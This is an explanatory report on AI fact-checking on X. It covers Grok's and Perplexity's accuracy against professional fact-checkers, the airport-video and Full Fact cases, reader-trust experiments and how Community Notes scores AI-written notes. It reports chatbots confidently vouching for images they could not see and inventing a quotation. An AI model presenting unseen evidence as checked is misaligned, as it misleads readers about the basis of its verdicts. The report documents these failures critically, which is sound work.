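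A politician speaking at a normal pace says about 165 words in the 66 seconds it takes to check one claim. Claims can also queue up. If the speakers in a 90-minute debate make two checkable claims a minute, a system that handles one claim at a time needs 198 minutes for all 180 and delivers its last verdict almost two hours after the debate ends. Running several copies would clear the queue, but each verdict would still arrive more than a minute after the claim.

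Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. Suppose, to use invented figures, that transcription and speaker separation preserve the meaning of 95% of claims, and rewriting preserves 90% of those. If the checker is then right 76.4% of the time, as ClaimCheck was on clean text, the system gets 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.764, or about 65%, of its claims right. A garbled claim may still get the right label by luck, but accuracy on typed claims overstates accuracy on speech.

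Fact-checking systems can save time on retrieval. *FlashCheck* (2025) removed part of a Wikipedia collection and compressed the search index for the rest. On the 2024 US presidential debate, this pipeline ran 3.4 times as fast as a classical one that searched the full collection, with no significant loss of accuracy. It also works on ordinary processors, so a small newsroom could run it. But a prepared copy of Wikipedia can't contain a statistic published that afternoon, and politicians often cite new statistics. All these systems date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models would probably be both faster and more accurate.

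### Grok and Perplexity against professional fact-checkers

The main evidence on the public bots comes from Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, who collected English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They have revised the study several times, so its figures vary by version. The first section gave an early estimate of almost 1.4 million requests. The February 2026 version, *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841. The figures below for the latest version, from September 2026, are those that Wack and Warren report.

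| Version | Requests | Posts that fact-checkers rated | Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | Agreement among fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1,671,841 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 1,555,275 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

The revision changes the conclusion. In February, Grok agreed with the professionals significantly less often than they agreed with one another. In the larger sample the gap is 1.4 points, and with 188 posts the margin of error on Grok's figure alone is up to about seven points. The later data therefore don't show whether Grok was worse than a fact-checker at matching other fact-checkers or equally good.

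The three fact-checkers hired for the study disagreed with one another on four posts in ten, so 57.9% agreement does not mean a 42.1% error rate. Lee and colleagues found less disagreement between Snopes and PolitiFact, perhaps because those organisations choose claims they can settle, while X users ask about whatever they see.

A simple model gives an idea of what the figure might mean. Assume three labels (true, false and mixed), and suppose each fact-checker is right with probability *p*, with errors that are independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

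*p*² + (1 − *p*)² / 2

which comes to 59.3% when *p* is about 75%. A perfect checker would therefore match them only 75% of the time, and a checker that matched them 57.9% of the time would be right on about 73% of posts. The assumptions are crude, since fact-checkers probably stumble on the same posts and some posts may have no single right label. Still, Grok's accuracy was probably well above 57.9%, if still far short of what a reader would want from a referee.

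The February version also compared the two bots' ratings of the same posts. They agreed on 52.6% of the posts and contradicted each other on 13.6%, with one answering "true" and the other "false". On the remaining third, at least one presumably gave an intermediate rating. At least one bot must be wrong in each contradiction, so their error rates across all the posts they both rated must average at least 6.8%.

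The contradictions matter more because the two bots have different audiences. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. (The study also included a survey experiment on whether the answers change minds, which the next section covers.)

### The public bot and the model behind it

In these studies, "Grok" can mean either the public bot that replies in threads on X or a Grok model that developers reach through an API, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. The company decides which model the bot runs, what instructions it gets, how much of the thread it reads and how long it may take, and can change any of these without notice. Developers using the API choose the model, write their own instructions and decide what evidence to supply.

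In the February version, the API models did better than the bot. According to Rand's thread announcing the results, the bot agreed with fact-checkers 55% of the time. Grok 4, accessed through the API, agreed with them 64% of the time, as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the public setting, because the bot may have been running an older model, but it shows that testing an API model can't replace testing what users see.

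That caution also applies to the September figure. Wack and Warren attribute the 57.9% to "Grok-3" but don't specify whether the verdicts came from the bot's public replies. If they came from the API, part of the apparent improvement since February could reflect the switch from public replies to the API.

### What Grok answered in early 2026

Wack and Warren examined Grok's verdicts for a random tenth of the replies on X that tagged it with phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026, a sample of 47,899 requests. The full number must have been about 480,000, or some 8,000 a day. Renault and colleagues' total works out at about 6,400 a day, even though it includes more kinds of wording and a second bot, so people seem to be asking more often.

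The sample contains Grok's answers on 24,439 posts, excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sorted the answers into four groups.

| Grok's verdict | Share of answered posts |
|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed | 20.0% |
| Declined | 2.1% |

Of the 19,042 posts that got a clear verdict, Grok called 51.4% true. This doesn't establish that half of the posts people doubt are accurate, because a bot that chose its verdicts by coin toss would produce nearly the same figure.

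Grok's verdicts were not random, though. Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model with web search. When that model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. That is far higher than the 52.6% agreement between the two bots in 2025, partly because this check left out posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve and treated Grok's mixed verdicts separately. Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because both may have read the same wrong report.

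Community Notes offer a second, partial check. By October 2026, about 1.6% of the posts that Grok called true carried a visible note flagging them as misleading. In more than a third of those notes, the writers objected only to framing, missing context or side details, so visible notes contradicted the substance of at most 1% of Grok's "true" verdicts. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody had written a note on 89.6% of these posts.

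Only 2.1% of users got no verdict, and Grok admitted that it couldn't tell even less often than that, because the category also includes answers that dodged the question or addressed something else. Some of the mixed verdicts may have been appropriately cautious. But most of the questions came within hours of a post, when evidence is thinnest. By the reasoning in the previous section, a checker with so little evidence should often decline to give a verdict unless wrong verdicts do little harm.

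Only 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source that readers could check. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. A reader who is told "reports confirm this" can't find out which reports, or whether they have since changed.

These figures depend on how accurately the small model classified Grok's replies. Two people who classified 100 of the replies agreed with each other 84% of the time and with the model 74%. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a reply was mixed. When a person and the model both classified a reply as a clear verdict, they agreed on which verdict at least 96% of the time, so the 51.4% is more reliable than the 20.0%.

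### Who sees the replies, and how many are wrong

Most of Grok's replies reach few people. In the 169,137 exchanges that Bobek and colleagues sampled, the median reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. Almost 80% of the requests came in the middle of an existing conversation, where few readers scroll. About 18% of requests asked Grok to verify something, and 37% asked for information.

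They also found that 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once, and concluded that adoption is widespread but shallow. The sampling probably inflates that share, because someone who asked ten times might appear only once in a random sample of replies and be counted as a one-time user.

The bot's median reply time fell from 2.68 minutes in spring 2025 to 59 seconds in early 2026, according to Wack and Warren, though the later sample contains only requests for verification.

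Wrong verdicts can reach many people in total even when few people see each one. If 10% of the answers to the 1.55 million requests that Renault and colleagues studied were wrong, that would be about 155,000 wrong verdicts, or roughly 640 a day. The 10% is only an illustration. Contradictions between the two bots imply an error rate of at least about 7% on the posts they both rated, and the simple model above would put the rate at 27%, though many of those errors would be confusions between "mixed" and a clear verdict. At the median of 44 views each, 155,000 wrong replies would have 6.8 million views in total, and the real number would probably be higher because a few replies get far more views than the median.

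Excluding jokes and requests that get no answer would lower the 1.55 million figure, but including other languages would raise it. The figure covers only English, and more than half of the prompts that Bobek and colleagues collected were in other languages.

Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict about fast-moving news or conflict imagery, while accepting that Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong across many posts. Indicator therefore tracks which posts attract the most requests, because when many users ask "is this true?", that is a useful sign that a post needs checking, whatever Grok replies.

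### One fake airport, 312 replies

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), tracks how Grok answered the same question hundreds of times under one viral post. In June 2025, after Iran had fired missiles at Israel, someone posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, said it was real and challenged doubters to ask Grok. The uploader asked too, and Grok contradicted him. The video still had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times.

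Until a Community Note appeared, Grok said in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. In another 3%, it accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. It sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. In some replies, it attributed the damage to a Houthi missile that had hit the airport area the month before, on May 4. In others, it identified the airport as Beirut's, Gaza's or Tehran's and claimed that lettering in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only lettering was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

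About one user in three got the wrong answer, and users couldn't tell from a single reply that the next person might get the opposite one. X could have detected the disagreement with a program that compared the replies under one post, and the program could have made Grok's replies express uncertainty.

The note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the footage real. Once people had done the checking, the bot passed on the result within a minute. But the new replies didn't change the earlier ones, so people who had asked before the note appeared would have had to ask again.

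If fast answers discourage people from writing notes, they may cut off the evidence that makes the answers better. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected what participation in Community Notes would have been without Grok. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection in the three months after the launch. The projection rests on only three months of earlier data, and something else may have changed at the same time, so this is suggestive at best. (Automated writers have since filled some of the gap, as the first section mentioned.)

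DFRLab also found a claim that Grok handled well. A post seen over four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent, safe in Israel. The same user had posted the story before as an April Fool's joke. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently answered that it couldn't verify the claim. Grok was assessing a statement here rather than images, as it was with the airport video, which may help explain the better result.

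### Full Fact's questions before publication

In February 2026, Full Fact began a test separate from the daily questions described in the section on stated confidence. Its reporters took claims they were about to debunk and put a neutral question about each to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini, just before publishing their article and again afterwards. Asking before publication handles the problem of leaked fact-checks better than most benchmarks do, because Full Fact's verdict wasn't yet online, although another organisation's might have been.

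In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It gave no total for the questions asked, so this isn't an error rate. The list is informative even so. It has 33 errors from before publication, some of them shared by several models, and 27 of those concern pictures or video:

| What the models got wrong | Errors before publication | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or edited picture or video | 14 | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called an AI-generated image of a broken Ryanair window real |
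| Apparently genuine picture or video | 11 | Grok and ChatGPT took a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv |
| Fiction | 2 | ChatGPT took a video game clip for Israeli missile defences |
| Statement or document | 6 | Grok denied that Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales |

The models usually corrected their errors after Full Fact published an article on the claim. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer. Grok cited Full Fact's article when it corrected an error about burning ambulances in London, and a Gemini model also cited Full Fact when it stopped repeating a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. But five errors persisted, and one correction added a new error. Grok withdrew a quotation it had invented for Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer wrongly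 denied that he was the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API, which isn't what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel. It said the same claims were "consistently debunked" when it entered them on the Gemini website. X didn't respond.

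OpenAI's point about links is the strongest of these. A model that can't open a link can only infer what a picture shows from the surrounding text, which would explain why ChatGPT identified a supposed political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale. But this is only a partial defence, because these models described or vouched for pictures they hadn't seen, when their answers should have disclosed that they couldn't see them.

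Google's retest is less persuasive because it took place after Full Fact contacted the company, when the fact-checks were already available to search. It shows that Gemini can find a published debunking. The complaint about old models is fair for Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what was then Google's newest generation, made seven of the 33 errors, alone or with other models. Grok was involved in 23 and ChatGPT in nine.

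### Authenticating a picture is a separate task

A system checks a statement by looking for evidence about the world, but to authenticate a picture it has to establish where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it. The results can differ, because a genuine photograph of a fire can illustrate a false claim about where the fire was, and a fabricated one can illustrate an event that really happened.

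Fabricated pictures of real events seem to be especially hard for chatbots. On 24 September 2026, President Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. By the next morning, an altered Getty Images photograph was circulating on X in which Elon Musk appeared to balance cutlery on his finger at the table. The original, by Kevin Dietsch, was easy to find online. Novak (2026) asked four chatbots about the altered version for the Gizmodo article *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*.

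| Chatbot | Verdict on the altered photograph | Reason or detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Real | The people, clothing and room match the documented event |
| ChatGPT | Fake | Recognised it as an altered version |
| Gemini | Not authentic | The fork and spoon look warped and fused |
| Copilot | Not enough evidence | None reported |

Novak asked Grok again, and it replied that it was sure, with "no indication it's AI-generated or manipulated". The details it listed were correct, but they showed only that the dinner took place, with those guests in that room. An altered photograph of the dinner would match them too. Grok made the same mistake in June 2025 with an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. DFRLab found that it had relied on accurate reports from CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN, which confirmed that Iranian strikes had happened but not that the video showed them.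 A better method is to search for earlier copies of a picture and compare them, which for the dinner photograph would have turned up Dietsch's original.

One picture on one morning isn't enough to rank the chatbots. Ten days earlier, three others had failed to identify an AI-generated image of the president with an aide on a golf course. *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem* (Novak, 2026) reports that Claude saw signs of a real photograph, including consistent lighting and anatomically correct hands, and that Copilot and ChatGPT answered similarly. Misshapen hands used to give AI images away, but correct hands are now very weak evidence that an image is real.

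Specialised detectors can be just as wrong and sound more precise. When similar images circulated in December, ZeroGPT rated one "93% real", and another tool also called it real with high confidence. A check for invisible watermarks then showed that the images came from OpenAI's tools, according to Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* A watermark is strong evidence that a picture is artificial, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is genuine, because many image generators don't add a mark that a given tool can read. Gemini had handled this correctly in September, when it reported that the golf-course image lacked Google's watermark but might still be AI-generated.

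It is hard to tell how much these failures should count against Grok overall. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic, while almost 90% were about whether a statement was true. If that is right, the failures that make the news come from a small and unusually difficult share of requests. But the model that sorted the requests used only the text of the post and reply, so it may well have missed some cases where someone wrote "is this true?" under a video to ask whether the footage was real. The share of requests about authenticity is probably also higher during a war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the volume and reach of manipulated content in the 2026 Iran war as far greater than in earlier conflicts.

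## How do readers respond to machine verdicts, right and wrong?

Readers tend to believe a machine's verdict whether or not it is right. In an experiment published in July 2026, when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. A machine's stated confidence affects how readily people accept its verdict, but there is little evidence that it helps them spot wrong verdicts. X's Community Notes lets human raters block a bad note before the public sees it, though most notes never appear publicly.

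### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In the headline experiment mentioned earlier, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, Matthew DeVerna's team showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines. A second also saw an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, March 2023, without search) under each one, a third could click to reveal that answer, and a fourth saw a fact check written by a person. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others decided whether to share it.

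The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Showing everyone ChatGPT's answers lowered discernment by 4.5 points, though this could be chance (the 95% interval runs from −10.0 to +0.9). The human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points.

That gap is weak evidence of whether people prefer human fact-checkers. The human checks were always right, and they also included whether the publisher was trustworthy. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but of the 20 true ones, it called only three true, called four false and was unsure about 13. The researchers also collected the human-check data a year after the rest.

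Most of the harm came from two kinds of verdict. ChatGPT wrongly called four true headlines false, which lowered belief in them by an average of 12.75 points. It gave uncertain verdicts on two false headlines, which raised belief in them by an average of 9.12 points. Because everyone saw all 40 headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost. Both effects rest on very few headlines, so their exact size may not carry over to other news.

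*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports much better results with a newer system. The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed them with a chatbot, and rated them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with live search and opened every answer with "true", "false" or "unverifiable". The researchers assigned the chatbots in the first study and let participants choose one in the second.

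| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, assigned (412 people) | Change in trust, chosen (293 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered people's trust in them as much as right ones raised it. A chatbot that always answered "true" or "false" would therefore have to be right slightly more than half the time to raise trust in true headlines on average. These chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines correctly, well above that threshold. The ChatGPT of 2023 fell below it, with three right verdicts and four wrong ones.

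Belief in false headlines barely changed even though ChatGPT was nearly always right about them, so its accuracy doesn't explain the result. The human checks barely changed belief either. The yes-or-no question may be the reason, because someone who already disbelieved a headline couldn't show that they now disbelieved it more.

He and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: their chatbot could search and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and people could converse with the chatbot instead of reading a fixed answer. The study's design may also have contributed. Every participant rated the same headline before and after talking to the chatbot, and no comparison group rated it twice without that conversation. Some people may have changed their rating because they guessed that the researchers expected them to.

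### Does it matter whose chatbot it is?

Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans as part of their study of Grok and Perplexity. Reading the machine fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Telling participants that a check came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats respond to it differently, but telling them it came from Perplexity did not.

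He and colleagues gave two chatbots opposite political slants and found that this had little effect on readers' trust in headlines. One chatbot was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles and searched outlets such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC, while the other leaned right and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Most participants recognised the slant, but it affected their trust only in true headlines that were politically distant from them. A chatbot raised trust in those headlines somewhat less if it also seemed politically distant. The slant did not change how far trust in false headlines fell.

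However, both chatbots also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and both were usually right. The experiment therefore varied the sources and tone much more than the verdicts. People believed the wrong verdicts too, so a chatbot whose slant led it to wrong verdicts could do real damage. It would also attract users easily, since 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one when they could choose.

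The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The slanted chatbots had no brand, while many Americans already had an opinion of Grok. Distrust of one company's product also may not extend to AI in general. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Isolde Hegemann of the London School of Economics tested several kinds of fact-check on 1,450 Republicans in a simulated social media feed. She concludes in an article for the blog USAPP (2025) that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misleading posts.

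### Does stated uncertainty protect readers?

Even an inconclusive verdict can change what readers believe. "Unsure" verdicts raised belief in false headlines in DeVerna's experiment, while "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in them in the experiment by He and colleagues. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with a statement that the claim was possible, which sounds like mild support, whereas "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning when it comes from a chatbot that has just searched the web. But "unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines in one of the two studies, so it didn't reliably help people tell true from false.

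Percentages have a similar problem. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict from a small open model, its certainty and two evidence documents. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Verdicts shown | Share that people chose to use |
|---|---|
| Correct | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 35.7% |
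| Certainty above 50% | 62.6% |
| Certainty below 50% | 46.5% |

People clearly paid attention to the certainty figure. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that wrong verdicts were as likely to come with high certainty as with low. The figure therefore couldn't help anyone spot an error, and the experiment doesn't show what effect a well-calibrated figure would have. Replacing the number with a written explanation of the model's uncertainty did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts.

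*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) comes closer to answering that question, although its task wasn't fact-checking. People misused an overconfident system's advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for a well-calibrated one. Only 26% of those given the overconfident system noticed that it was overconfident. So good calibration probably protects readers to some extent, but they can't be expected to notice when it's missing.

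Displaying a system's uncertainty can backfire. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested four ways of presenting it, and people relied too much on wrong advice with all of them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it for each relation stated in the answer made them less likely to click links or search the web, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked.

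Evidence looks like a more promising safeguard. In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that 80 crowdworkers relied too heavily on a model's explanations when these were wrong, and warned against substituting explanations for reading the sources. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both source documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links supplied in earlier studies. Participants in the Warren experiment who also got a written explanation opened fewer documents. But every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people would have accepted without them.

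### How Community Notes selects notes

Community Notes relies on raters to catch errors. Contributors rate a proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. An algorithm then looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both like. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out its core formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*

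Here *μ* is the overall average, *iᵤ* is how generous the rater usually is, and *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The algorithm infers the viewpoints from past ratings, and they roughly match political left and right. If only right-leaning raters like a note, the last term accounts for most of their support. The note's helpfulness score, *iₙ*, is the part of its ratings that the other terms don't account for. A note generally appears publicly only if it scores at least 0.40, its viewpoint isn't too extreme, and it passes some further checks.

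The algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. If a note has *k* ratings, and *r* is the average support left after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, its score is approximately

*iₙ* = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9)

| Average remaining support | Ratings needed for a score of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |

This prevents a few early enthusiasts from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other core check, and found that a third had enough support per rating and lacked only the volume. Many will never get it. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. (X has since added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.)

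### A field test of machine-written notes

Li and Bakker ran an automated note writer on X under these rules and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, who could see which notes came from AI. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes by a similar margin, but the estimated margin among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01. The AI notes had the largest advantage on posts about health and pseudoscience, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

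Even so, only 13.07% of the machine's notes appeared publicly, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this gap to timing. X gave the program a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The machine's notes received a median of 22 ratings, and the human notes received 51. By the formula above, a note with average remaining support of 0.5 would score 0.35 with 22 ratings and stay hidden, but with 51 ratings it would score 0.43 and could appear.

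To test this explanation, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The machine's notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). More of them also qualified for display (2.40% against 1.89%), though that difference could be due to chance. Timing could therefore plausibly explain the lower display rate, but the test doesn't show that the machine's notes would otherwise have appeared more often than human ones. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties.

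R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, found by contrast that AI notes appeared 18.0% of the time and human notes 8.9%. But AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. Human notes also appeared 18% of the time on the posts that Li and Bakker's program covered, so much of the difference may come from the choice of posts.

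### "Helpful" does not mean "accurate"

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so a false note can pass if it seems plausible to both sides. An accurate note can fail because one side dislikes it or because nobody thinks the post needs correcting.

The machine's notes seem to have received higher ratings because of their sourcing and tone, not because raters saw fewer errors in them. Raters credited them with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often, according to Li and Bakker. In unfavourable ratings, raters marked the machine's notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%). They also more often considered the machine's notes unnecessary, for example when it had corrected a joke.

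Raters catch many errors. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) found AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term, and raters kept them from appearing. But an unpublished note can still do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a note that an AI writer proposed in October 2025, claiming that MSNBC's video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was current and the note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted.

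The notes that do appear may still be very accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines in which 97% were judged entirely accurate. But that study was published in 2024, before X admitted AI writers, and covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. A comparable audit of recent AI notes would be more informative than more helpfulness ratings.

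### Waiting for a note or asking Grok

Human review takes time. Laprevotte reports that only 9% of notes appear publicly, on average 26 hours after the post. Rating may not account for most of that delay. R Street found that notes that reached a verdict did so a median of about six hours after submission, with almost no difference between AI and human notes. But 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for a verdict, some because they had too few ratings and others because only one side supported them.

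Laprevotte cites earlier findings that 91% of posts with a proposed note never get a visible one, and that the notes that do appear have typically come after about 80% of a post's engagement. If all these posts were equally popular, only about 2% of their engagement would happen while a note was visible. The real share is probably higher, because popular posts attract more raters and notes may now appear faster. Still, Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

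Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that putting warnings on some false posts may also mislead people into assuming that posts without warnings are true.

Grok answers in about a minute and seldom declines, but nobody reviews its verdicts before it posts them. If its readers respond like the participants in the July 2026 experiment, its replies probably improve trust on average, since it seems to be right well over half the time. That average doesn't help readers who get a wrong answer, and they have no reliable way of knowing that they did. A quick reply is more useful to someone deciding whether to share a post now, but a note is better for a post that will still be circulating tomorrow, because everyone who sees the post also sees the correction.

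### When machines write most of the visible notes

AI writers have taken over much of Community Notes in about a year.

| Period | AI share of visible notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5% to 10% a day, from eight accounts | CJR |
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | about 18% | Indicator |
| May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight contributors | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52%, from one program | Miller and colleagues |

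The program in the last row is the Community Writer, built by X's Community Notes team. It predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, has two Grok models research and draft notes, and discards most of the drafts. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings. In June, it considered 682,889 posts from its largest list, submitted notes on 8,981 and got a note displayed on 946.

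More posts now get a correction, with the number of notes that become visible each day up 86% since AI writers arrived. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but it could also mean that fewer people are looking for posts to correct. R Street found that the number of human notes held fairly steady until March, which is weak evidence against a decline, but that was before the AI share passed half.

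The program also saves the volunteers time, as its notes account for 52% of visible notes but only 22% of ratings. It does this by favouring notes that raters are likely to approve. One of its writing models was trained on notes that people had found helpful, another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to earn that rating, and X lets AI writers submit more notes if raters approve of their earlier ones. Notes usually need good sources to win approval, but approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. If raters share a misconception, this process does little to encourage notes that challenge it.

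Human raters still decide which notes appear, so the system depends on having enough raters who judge independently. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes collaborative notes, which X is also testing and which a language model drafts and people then rate.

Instant replies and notes are also becoming less independent of each other. Grok cites Community Notes, as it did with the fake airport video, and Grok models now write many of those notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, even the human writers sometimes cited Grok, which accounted for 2.6% in their table of cited sources. When Grok and a note agree, both may therefore contain the same model's mistake.
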